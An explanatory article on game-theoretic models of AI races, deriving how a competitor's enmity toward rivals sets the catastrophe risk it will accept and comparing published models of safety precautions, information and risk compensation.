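# Enmity in AI races: how the cost of a rival's victory leads states and companies to accept catastrophe risk

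## What enmity is and how it sets the largest acceptable risk

In an AI race, companies or states each try to be first to build an AI system powerful enough to bring its owner a large commercial, military or political advantage. Such a system could also escape its developers' control or set off a war that nobody intended, and the harm would fall on every competitor and on people who never took part. Researchers who model AI races treat this catastrophe as a single event that is disastrous for everyone, and work out how large a chance of it a competitor will accept in order to finish first. This depends largely on how much the competitor minds losing, which they call enmity.

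The problem is older than AI. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, calculated that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all complex life. His calculations were wrong, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) recounts that the physicists kept worrying until the first test in 1945, which they carried out anyway. The United States built the bomb partly out of fear that Nazi Germany was building one too. Heads of AI companies now describe their own position in similar terms. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. One obstacle to such a slowdown, according to the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is that a firm may expect its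 competitors to carry on regardless if it holds back.

### Speed, safety and the other side's choice

Races are dangerous largely because precautions usually take time or reduce performance. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The safety-performance trade-off is the rate at which giving up precautions makes a competitor faster or more likely to win. Stafford and colleagues give the example of President Eisenhower, who authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that a breakdown in communications could not stop them from responding. He knew that this also made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

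How much a team gains by cutting safety depends on how close its rivals are in capability. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A small cut in safety can therefore decide the race when teams are nearly level, while a team gains little by dropping precautions when capabilities differ widely.

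A competitor's best choice therefore depends on what the others do. The standard tool for such situations is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend wants to leave for the other shop alone. An equilibrium need not be good for the competitors. Two racers can both be cutting corners and wish that neither were, yet each would lose by being the only one to stop.

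International relations scholars distinguish between absolute gains, which are what a state gets, and relative gains, which are what it gets compared with a rival. Powell's 1991 article *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* describes structural realists as expecting states to care largely about relative gains, and neoliberal institutionalists as expecting them to focus on absolute ones. A state that cares about relative gains counts a rival's success as a loss even when the rival has taken nothing from it.

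The political science essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) draws on Powell's later article, from 1994, to argue that a state's concern about a rival's gains depends on its security environment, for instance on whether attack is easier than defence, and is not a fixed trait of states or of certain governments. The concern can therefore grow or shrink. The number of competitors also matters. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* finds that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less among several.

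### Enmity as a ratio

Enmity, e, is a competitor's loss if its rival wins safely, divided by its loss if a catastrophe happens, with both losses measured from the competitor's own safe win. If the competitor values its own safe win at 1 and a catastrophe at 0, it values its rival's safe win at 1 − e.

Armstrong and colleagues introduced this scale. At e = 0, a competitor does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as the catastrophe. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), e = 0.4 means the rival's victory is 40% as bad as the catastrophe. Stafford and colleagues set a win at 0, a loss at −e and a disaster at −1, which shifts every value down by one without changing how bad a loss is relative to a disaster. In their example of a new American weapon, Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to have it first, but Russia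 might.

Enmity, as defined here, does not require hatred. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model only maximise profit, and a rival's progress is a loss to each firm because its own profit falls as the rival's capability rises. Enmity is always below 1 in this model because disaster ends both firms' profits for good, while a firm that has fallen behind still earns something.

Enmity is a ratio, so it depends on both the cost of losing to the rival and the cost of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe becomes ten times as bad while losing to the rival stays as bad as before, e falls to a tenth of its value, so a competitor at 0.3 drops to 0.03. A competitor that counts only part of the damage from a catastrophe has a higher e. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count only their own lost profits, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted some of the harm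 to society. Counting that harm would increase the ratio's denominator and lower e.

Roussel and colleagues measure the loss from a rival's victory and the loss from a catastrophe separately. They give a safe win the value 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, where W is the winner's advantage and C is the harm from losing control of the system. The difference between a safe win and a catastrophe is 1 + C, so e = W/(1 + C). With W = 1 and C = 1, enmity is 0.5. Raising C tenfold, to 10, lowers enmity to about 0.09 rather than 0.05, because the full loss includes the forgone win and so grows only from 2 to 11. They present values of C above 1 as a departure from the 2013 model, but for a single competitor's decision only the notation differs. The older scale already allowed a catastrophe to be arbitrarily bad, with a worse one represented by a smaller e.

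### The largest risk worth taking

Suppose a competitor must choose now between rushing and holding back. If it rushes, it wins for certain, and its system causes a catastrophe with probability p. If it holds back, the rival wins for certain, and the rival's system causes a catastrophe with probability q.

Rushing yields 1 unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected value is 1 − p. Holding back yields 1 − e unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected value is (1 − q)(1 − e). Rushing is better when

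1 − p > (1 − q)(1 − e),

which rearranges to

p < q + e(1 − q).

The right-hand side is the tolerable risk, p*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the competitor still prefers rushing to letting its rival win. Its first term, q, is the risk the competitor would face even if it let the rival win. The second term is the added probability of catastrophe it will accept to stop the rival from winning. This term includes the factor 1 − q because stopping the rival only matters if the rival would have won safely. Armstrong and colleagues use the same comparison to work out how far a second-placed team will cut its precautions to overtake the leader.

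A given level of enmity is perhaps easiest to understand when the rival is perfectly safe, so that q = 0 and p* = e. A competitor with e = 0.3 would then accept up to a 30% chance of catastrophe to keep that rival from winning.

If the rival also carries some risk, with e = 0.3 and q = 0.1, holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the competitor gains by rushing as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 0.37. A bystander bears the catastrophe risk but does not care which competitor wins, so e = 0 and the formula gives a limit of 0.1. The bystander wants the competitor to rush only if it is safer than the rival it would displace. When the chance of catastrophe is between 0.1 and 0.37, rushing benefits the competitor but harms the bystander. This range is due entirely to enmity and has width e(1 − q), here 0.27.

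| Enmity (e) | Rival's risk (q) | Racer accepts up to (p*) | Bystander accepts up to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.10 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In the third row, where the rival is reckless, the racer now tolerates a 65% risk and the bystander tolerates 50%, so the gap between them has narrowed. "Our rival is careless" and "our rival must not win" are therefore different arguments for rushing, though people often make them together. A bystander who believes the rival is careless has reason to accept the first argument, but only someone who shares the enmity has reason to accept the second.

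In the fourth row, the catastrophe is ten times worse, which cuts the gap from 27 percentage points to under 3. It is less clear whether a worse catastrophe would deter anyone in practice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, models a race in which a harm that falls equally on everyone cancels out of the decision to launch first.

At e = 1 the tolerable risk p* reaches 1, and above that the formula gives values greater than 1, which are impossible for a probability. With e = 1.2 and q = 0.1, for instance, p* is 1.18. Such a competitor would rush even if catastrophe were certain, because it prefers shared ruin to a safe victory for the other side. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other this much but leave them out. Stafford and colleagues also keep e below 1, reasoning that leaders of two rival states might both prefer the other's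 global dominance to the annihilation of both countries. This assumption is plausible for most governments most of the time, but it may not hold for a leader who expects to be killed after a defeat.

### When winning is uncertain

The formula makes two strong assumptions. The first is that a side will win if it rushes and lose to its rival if it holds back. The second is that somebody will launch.

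If rushing gives a competitor only an even chance of winning and holding back gives it none, p* stays the same, provided p still means the risk if that competitor wins. When the rush fails, the competitor is in the same position as if it had held back. The tolerable risk falls if the competitor could also win without rushing. Suppose careful work carries no risk of catastrophe and wins with probability v, while rushing wins with the higher probability w. The tolerable risk is then p* multiplied by (1 − v/w). This formula includes the safety-performance trade-off, because the difference between w and v is how much dropping precautions raises the chance of winning.

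If two equally capable competitors with e = 0.3 are both careful, each has an even chance of winning, and the race is worth 0.85 to each. Rushing alone raises a competitor's chance of winning from ½ to 1, so it will accept a catastrophe risk of up to 0.3 × ½, or 15%. If its rival is already rushing, a careful competitor has no chance of winning, and the full formula applies. Because p* is always above q when e is above 0, a competitor whose rush would be just as risky as its rival's will always rush if its rival does.

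With a 10% risk, rushing is therefore the better choice whatever the other does, and both end up with 0.765 instead of 0.85. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. With a 20% risk the game resembles the coffee shops. Both being careful is an equilibrium, worth 0.85 to each, and so is both rushing, worth 0.68, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. (Races among many teams need a fuller calculation.)

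Roussel and colleagues' condition for a state to pause while its rival pauses is the same rule with q = 0. In the first case they plot, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and raises a tied state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. The multiplier is then roughly 0.39, so racing against a pausing rival is worthwhile only for a state whose enmity is above that level.

### When nobody has to launch

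The second assumption does not distinguish fear from greed. When its rival wins, a competitor misses the prize and may also end up worse off than it is today. Enmity is the sum of these two losses.

Suppose two companies both have e = 0.3. The first would gain a lot by winning but would be about as well off as it is now if its rival won, so today's situation is worth 0.7 to it, the same as losing. The second would gain little by winning and suffer a lot by losing, so today's situation is worth 0.95 to it. If a perfectly safe rival is about to launch, both companies will accept up to a 30% risk of catastrophe to launch first. If the rival is making no progress, the first will still accept up to 30%, but the second will accept only 5%. A pause that both could trust would therefore suit the second company very well but offer the first almost nothing.

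Some models measure the value of dominance by itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assigns a value of 1 to a kept agreement between two states and 0 to catastrophe, and expresses the value of dominance as a multiple of the agreement's value. A state that valued dominance at 2 and was sure of achieving it unless catastrophe struck would break the agreement at any risk of catastrophe below 50%.

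*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim that, because whoever holds back may lose everything, restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. The post gives winning a positive value, losing an equal negative value and the present state of affairs a value of 0. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a competitor whose rival is not building has no reason to build once the risk exceeds 10%. This threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, and it is 50% only if winning is as good as catastrophe is bad.

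The argument holds as long as each side is confident that the other has stopped, and the post identifies verification and assurance as the hard part. Without that confidence, enmity again affects how much risk each side will accept. With the same payoffs, losing is 2 worse than winning and catastrophe is 10 worse, so e = 0.2. A competitor that expects a safe rival to launch will therefore accept up to a 20% risk of catastrophe, twice what it would accept if the rival had stopped.

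A competitor can thus end up in a race it would never have started. The second company above, facing a rival about to launch, would take a gamble worth as little as 0.7, although staying as it was had been worth 0.95. Similarly, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has negative expected value for them.

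Public arguments against stopping usually mix these motives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons against a halt: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and it can be built safely. The first reason is mainly about enmity, the second is about the prize, and the third is a claim that p is low. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

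### Spite

Spite means giving something up to make a rival worse off. Between 1959 and 1962, Alvin Scodel and J. Sayer Minas ran laboratory games that seem to show it, and *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026) revisits one of them. If both players cooperated, each got 4 points. If only one competed, that player got 3 and the other got 1. If both competed, both got nothing. Competing lowered a player's own score by a point whatever the other did, yet at least one player competed in 72% of plays. Some may have misunderstood the game, since laboratories then did not routinely check comprehension. The experimenters thought players were often trying to maximise the difference between the two scores.

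Those players faced no threat from each other. A racer with high enmity may not want its rival to do badly; it may simply expect to be dominated if the rival wins. In the formula for p*, spite and fear of the same size produce the same e and the same tolerable risk. However, a believable promise that the winner will not dominate the loser lowers e for a racer that fears domination, but not for one that just wants its rival to do badly.

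## The 2013 model of an AI race, derived step by step

The formula for p* takes the rival's risk as given, but in a race the rival chooses that risk while guessing how careful everyone else will be. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium of these choices. They published their model as an Oxford technical report in October 2013 and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, and economists still cite it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, credits it with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives.

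### Teams, scores and payoffs

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its system causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels do not directly affect the risk, because the losers never launch their systems. If the winner's safety level is s, its expected payoff on the enmity scale is s, and each loser's is (1 − e)s.

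The number μ sets how much capability counts compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, two teams are close enough in capability for that to change the winner in only about one race in five. If μ is 0.1, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by giving up slightly more than a tenth of its precautions.

Such a contest need not drive precautions to zero, because a team that wins with no precautions is certain to cause a catastrophe, which is worth nothing to it. If all its rivals had dropped their precautions, a team would do better to keep some and win less often. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, makes this point about the book's shorter description of the model, in which safety sounds like purely a disadvantage.

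To find the equilibrium, suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. The cut does harm only if the team wins, so it lowers the team's expected payoff by ε times its chance of winning. The cut also makes the team slightly more likely to win, and winning instead of losing raises its payoff by es, the difference between s and (1 − e)s. Teams keep cutting until the loss equals the gain. If the loss is at least as large as the gain at s = 1, they stay fully safe.

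### When nobody knows any capability

Teams that know nothing about their own or anyone else's capability have no reason to behave differently, so all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. A cut of ε therefore costs ε/n. It changes the result only if the strongest rival is ahead by less than ε, which happens with probability ε/μ however many teams there are. The gain is then es × ε/μ, and setting it equal to the cost gives

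s = μ/(en),

or full safety if μ is at least en. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. Enmity and the number of teams enter only as a product, so doubling the number of teams does the same damage as doubling how much they mind losing.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the case in which a team does not know its own capability was close to the state of AI research when they wrote. In their view, organisations knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which route would lead to it.

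### When each team knows only its own capability

Each team now chooses its safety level s(x) based on its capability x. Armstrong and colleagues assume that more capable teams end up with higher scores, since otherwise a team would gain by giving up some of its capability. The most capable team therefore wins, and a team with capability x beats all n − 1 rivals with probability (x/μ)^(n−1). The added risk of disaster from cutting safety by ε lowers the team's expected payoff by ε times this probability.

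The gain depends on how close together the scores lie. Let s′ be the rate at which safety rises with capability. A rival with slightly more capability spends part of its advantage on being safer, and only the fraction 1 − s′ shows up in its score. A cut of ε therefore overtakes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′) higher. The chance that the strongest rival lies within a tiny distance d above x is d(n − 1)x^(n−2)/μ^(n−1). Putting these together, the gain balances the cost when

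es × (n − 1)x^(n−2)/μ^(n−1) × 1/(1 − s′) = (x/μ)^(n−1),

which simplifies to

es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′).

A straight line through zero, s = ax, solves this if ae(n − 1) = 1 − a. Hence a = 1/(en − e + 1), and

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. The weakest teams take the largest risks. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.45, and one with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2.

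### When all capabilities are public

If everyone knows every capability, only the top two teams matter. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its win is then worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team holds back as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

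The rule for p* also applies to the laggard, so the leader chooses the highest safety level at which the laggard won't try to overtake it. That level is Δ/e, or 1 if the lead Δ is at least e. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model and recovers the same rule in the limit where luck disappears. It also gives the laggard's safety level when the lead is smaller than e. That level is (1 − e)Δ/e, which makes the two scores equal. The laggard's lack of precautions endangers nobody directly, because the laggard never launches, but it keeps the leader from being any more careful.

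### How large the risk is

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall chance of catastrophe. For two teams and μ = 1, the risk with no information is 1 − 1/(2e), or 0 if e is at most 0.5. With private information, the winner's capability averages 2/3, so the risk is 1 − 2/(3(1 + e)). With public information, small leads are more common than large ones, and the risk is e − e²/3.

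| Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

In every cell the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team kept all its precautions, so cutting them only adds risk. At e = 1 with public information, each team expects 0.17 on average from the race, compared with 0.5 if both were fully safe.

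Knowing less is safer in this model, which Armstrong and colleagues describe as an information hazard, meaning that knowledge itself does harm. The risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, including their own, than when they have private or public information. Whether private or public information is worse depends on enmity and on μ. At e = 1, the two carry the same risk when μ is no more than 1, and private information is safer when μ is above 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 33% with private information and 42% with public. Later models change parts of this ranking.

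### Why the risk does not vanish with enmity

With private information, the risk falls only to 1/3, rather than to 0, as teams stop caring who wins. As e approaches 0, the divisor en − e + 1 approaches 1, so each team's safety level approaches its own capability. A team with capability 0.3 chooses a safety level of almost 0.3, and one with capability 0.9 chooses almost 0.9, so both have scores barely above 0.

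When scores bunch together like this, a team that cuts safety slightly overtakes many possible rivals. Halving a small enmity halves the value of each place gained, but it also roughly halves the distance between scores, so the same cut gains about twice as many places and the incentive to make it stays about the same. At exactly e = 0 the incentive disappears and full safety is an equilibrium, because overtaking is worth nothing and a cut can only reduce a payoff that everyone shares.

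This result deserves little weight as a forecast, because it depends on teams pursuing gains so small that a real organisation seems very unlikely to notice them. If two teams with e = 0.1 and μ = 1 both start at full safety, only a team with capability below 0.1 has any reason to cut safety, and the most it can gain is e²/4, or 0.0025. These cuts push the teams' scores closer together and make further cuts worthwhile, until the average payoff has dropped from 0.95 to about 0.58.

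The bunching also matters only because the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues let a higher score raise the chance of winning, at a rate they call decisiveness, m. When m is 0, every team is equally likely to win, and as m grows without limit, their model becomes the 2013 model. In their version, safety goes to 1 as enmity goes to 0. Cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by at most m × ε times that chance. If all the rivals are fully safe, each extra win is worth at most e, so the cut gains at most em for every 1 it loses, and no team leaves full safety if em is 1 or less. In their simulations, m = 10 counts as highly decisive, and even there two teams with e = 0.1 could both stay fully safe, while in the 2013 model the risk is 39%.

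### Skill, corner-cutting and the number of teams

Raising μ always lowers the risk or leaves it at zero, because precautions then cost little compared with the differences in capability between teams. Adding teams usually raises the risk. Here are the risks at e = 0.5:

| Teams | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
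| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

The exception is private information with a high μ, where five teams are slightly safer than two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For the same reason, risk falls faster as μ rises under private information than under public information. A dangerous winner requires every team to be weak when information is private, whereas it is enough for the top two to be close in capability when information is public.

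Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to change the number of teams. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams forgot each other's capabilities. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that fragmentation is dangerous, but for a different reason. In their model, as more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed and less to safety.

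The technology largely determines μ, so the 2013 report offers only one suggestion for raising it: directing research towards approaches where risk-taking brings little advantage. Some people doubt that precautions slow developers down much. In comments reproduced in *Superintelligence 28*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that customers may reward ethical companies, and that AI which works closely with people might need safety to be useful at all. One reader replied that no help is needed where incentives already favour safety, so attention should go to cases where they don't.

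The model can accommodate Brundage's doubt. If each unit of safety lowers the score by only half a unit, the race is the same as one with twice the μ. In the table, going from μ = 1 to μ = 2 with two teams and public information cuts the risk from 42% to 23%. Reducing how much precautions lower the score therefore helps a good deal, but the race to cut corners stops entirely only when precautions don't reduce performance at all or improve it.

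### Lowering enmity

Armstrong and colleagues think people can influence enmity directly, unlike μ. They suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Teams that cooperate this much might also agree to abandon the equilibrium, which would be most valuable when μ is low.

How much reducing enmity lowers the risk depends on what the teams know. With two teams, μ = 1 and public information, risk at low enmity is nearly equal to e, so any further reduction in enmity lowers the risk by almost the same amount. With no information, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the risk, and lowering it further has no effect. Reducing enmity helps least with private information, where cutting it by nine-tenths lowers the risk only from 67% to 39%.

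Emery-Xu and colleagues separate two causes of high enmity. States may already be rivals, as the United States and Germany were when the atomic bomb was built, or the technology may be so powerful that coming second is dangerous. Even bitter enemies have little reason to cut corners in a race to build a new fighter jet, because the loser is only slightly worse off. Trust-building mainly reduces rivalry. It probably does less when the technology would put the loser at the winner's mercy. Proposals for sharing the prize address that problem.

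Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams keep their private knowledge secret when capability or enmity is high, but they also concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### Where the assumptions matter

The model gives every team the same enmity. If the two teams' enmities differ in the public case, the leader's safety level is still Δ/e, but e is now the laggard's enmity alone. For example, the lead might be 0.1 and the laggard's enmity 0.5, with a leader that does not care who wins. If the laggard cuts safety enough to get in front, the leader can retake first place with a safety level 0.1 higher than the laggard's. Even an indifferent leader prefers that, because it makes a catastrophe less likely. The laggard cuts safety again, and the leader ends up at a safety level of 0.2, the same as if it shared the laggard's enmity. Making only the leading company or country less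 hostile would therefore not change the risk in this case.

Emery-Xu and colleagues study a related case in which competitors differ in how bad they think a catastrophe would be. They expect democracies to consider it worse than autocracies do, by analogy with the greater care democracies take to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

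Removing the cap at e = 1 would not change how teams balance cost and gain. With no information or private information, safety would keep falling smoothly as enmity rose above 1. With public information, it would stop falling, because a laggard cannot take less than zero precautions. A leader with an advantage of Δ can therefore always keep a safety level of Δ, however much the laggard hates the leader. Teams with enmity above 1 might act on it in other ways, such as sabotage, but the model would exclude these even without the cap, because it lets a team cause a catastrophe only by winning.

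The assumption that only the winner's precautions count is more optimistic. Competitors often run dangerous tests before anyone has won. During the space race, the United States failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded two months later. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, each team has less reason to be careful, because part of the benefit of its care goes to a rival. With no information, e = 1, μ = 1 and the highest score always winning, counting both sides' precautions equally lowers the safety level in their formula from 0.5 to 0.25.

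Each team in the 2013 model also chooses once. Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams reaching the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others, but no team in the model can make its restraint depend on what it sees a rival do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows this. In its model, two firms keep advancing until they stop for good, and each sees at once when the other stops. Eventually the technology reaches a level at which going further is not worth the risk to a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither firm goes further in any equilibrium. In the 2013 model, a leader that restored its precautions would be overtaken.

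That result depends partly on the payoffs as well as the timing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has already built, whereas the 2013 race has a single prize and ends only when someone wins it. Visible restraint would presumably be harder to sustain if the last step decided everything.

A team in the 2013 model also cannot stay out of the race. Choosing s = 1 means trying to win with a perfectly safe system, and some team always launches. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same assumption and suggest relaxing it, noting that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme. Roussel and colleagues let states choose between racing and pausing, but pausing in their formulas means setting s to 1. When both states pause, one of them still wins, so their moratorium is closer to an agreement to build safely than to an agreement not to build.

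Their version changes the model by making precautions all or nothing. Depending on how bad a catastrophe would be, there may be two stable outcomes, one where both sides pause and one where both race, and which one occurs depends on trust. In other cases, the leader pauses while the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues attribute these new outcomes to the yes-or-no choice and to letting a catastrophe be worse than defeat, though the 2013 scale already allowed the latter. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same kind of contest but let states choose any safety level, and they prove that there is only one equilibrium when capabilities are public. The two stable outcomes must therefore come from the yes-or-no choice. That choice reasonably describes a government deciding whether to ban something, but a company deciding how many more weeks to test a system is closer to the 2013 model, where safety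 can take any level.

To include a real option to stay out, the 2013 model would need to assign each team a value for a world in which nobody has launched, like the values of 0.7 and 0.95 that the two companies in the earlier example placed on today's situation. Without such values, the model can show how much a race reduces safety but not whether the teams would have been better off never starting.

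## Leaders, laggards and secrecy in races that unfold over time

Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once and cannot put off a launch to learn more. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, two states race over many periods and can wait to launch until they know more. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and at the end of every period each has the same fixed chance of moving up a level.

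In each period, a state at level 1 can wait or deploy the best version it knows how to build. A state at level 2 can also deploy a less capable version that it understands better. Deploying the best version causes a catastrophe with probability δ0, and deploying the less capable one does so with a smaller probability, δ1. A deployment can also fail harmlessly, and the race then continues. More capable versions fail less often, and if both states deploy, the more capable version gets the first chance to win. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it deploys safely and wins for certain.

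Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a catastrophe −1. Two patient states would reach level 3 without any risk, but a state that waits gives its rival the chance to deploy first. When a race has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the least risk, so their results describe states that coordinate as well as they can.

### When patience breaks down

In this race, more enmity either raises the chance of catastrophe or leaves it unchanged. How much enmity the states can have before any of them takes a risk depends on low-tech performance, L, the chance that deploying a level-1 version ends the race, in a win or a catastrophe.

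When both states are at level 2 and both wait, each has an even chance of mastering the technology first, so each has an expected loss of e/2. A state that instead deploys the less capable version takes a catastrophe risk of δ1, but has probability L of settling the race and avoiding that expected loss. Deploying is therefore worthwhile when L × e/2 is greater than δ1, or eL > 2δ1. With δ1 = 0.01 and L = 0.1, both states wait as long as e is at most 0.2, and the race carries no risk.

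Stafford and colleagues prove that eL also determines whether a close race is safer than an uneven one. They compare a tie, where both states are at level 2, with a gap, where one is at level 2 and the other at level 1. If eL is at most 2δ1, neither carries any risk. If eL is above 2δ1 but no higher than a second threshold, τ, the tie is riskier. Above τ, the gap is riskier. The proof requires a low δ1, an intermediate δ0 and knowledge that grows either slowly enough or quickly enough.

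They plot a case with δ1 = 0.01 and δ0 = 0.11, in which each state has a 1% chance per period of moving up a level. The model's other restrictions then keep L between 0.11 and 0.15. Solving it for L = 0.125 gives these chances of catastrophe:

| Enmity (e) | What the states do when one is behind | Risk from a gap | Risk from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.16 | Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| 0.16 to about 0.19 | Both wait unless the laggard catches up | 3.7% | 7.5% |
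| About 0.19 to 0.9 | The leader deploys its safer version and the laggard waits | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Above about 0.9 | The leader deploys its safer version and the laggard gambles | 45% | 7.5% |

In the third row, a tie is riskier than a gap by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. So a close race is barely more dangerous than a gap over most of the moderate range, but when the laggard gambles, a gap is six times as dangerous as a tie.

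The formula for p* explains why the laggard waits so long. An attempt that settles the race causes a catastrophe 8% of the time if the leader makes it (0.01/0.125) and 88% of the time if the laggard does. With q = 0.08, the tolerable risk reaches 88% when e is 0.87, and the chance of catching up by waiting raises the enmity threshold to about 0.9. A laggard with better technology would gamble at much lower enmity.

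### Close races and frustrated laggards

In other models, close races are more dangerous. Risk in the 2013 model under public information is highest when the top two teams are level, and Roussel and colleagues also find the temptation to race strongest near parity. The models differ in what a laggard gains by catching up. In those two, extra capability only narrows the difference in scores, which makes corner-cutting more likely to change the winner. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that catches up also learns a safer way to get the performance it already had, so it has less need to gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some laboratory support for worrying about laggards, since players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often.

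A laggard with very poor technology does not gamble at any level of enmity below 1, because cutting corners would hardly improve its chances of winning. The danger is greatest when the laggard is still capable of winning. With three states and intermediate enmity, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a race with a single leader.

Countries outside the race could in principle help the laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against applying this too generally and think reducing enmity may work better. Some help could also be conditional, as in *The IAEA Solution*, where a laggard gives up one technology in return for the leader's other discoveries.

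### When safer technology makes a race riskier

Risk compensation means using something more dangerously because it has become safer. Stafford and colleagues show that it can more than cancel the benefit of safety research.

In their example, one state starts ahead, and deploying a less capable version than a state's knowledge allows carries a 5% risk. At e = 0.3, both states deploy their most capable versions immediately if δ0 is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits. Above about 20%, the leader waits too, and both deploy only the less capable version even if the laggard catches up.

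Suppose researchers cut δ0 from 22% to 16%. In the model, with the same values, the overall chance of catastrophe rises from about 4% to 17%, because states that had been holding back now deploy at once. At e = 0.6, both states would already have deployed their most capable versions with δ0 at 22%, so the same research lowers the overall risk from about 24% to 17%.

When enmity is higher, safety research can still backfire, but it does so for more dangerous technologies. At e = 0.6, the overall risk peaks higher and at a larger δ0, and cutting δ0 from 35% to 25% raises the overall risk from about 8% to 27%. Safety research backfires over a smaller range at high enmity only because bitter rivals already take risks that milder ones would refuse.

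The forum post *notes on risk compensation* shows that the effect can occur without a rival. It cites Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, and then models a single AI lab. The probability that the lab's system causes no catastrophe is exp(−C/S), where C is the system's capability and S is the amount of safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the lab's payoff is C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe.

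The lab's best choice is C = S − k, or no deployment if S is below k. With k = 1 and S = 1, it deploys nothing and survival is certain. If safety work doubles to S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and the chance of survival falls to 61%. At S = 4, the chance is 47%.

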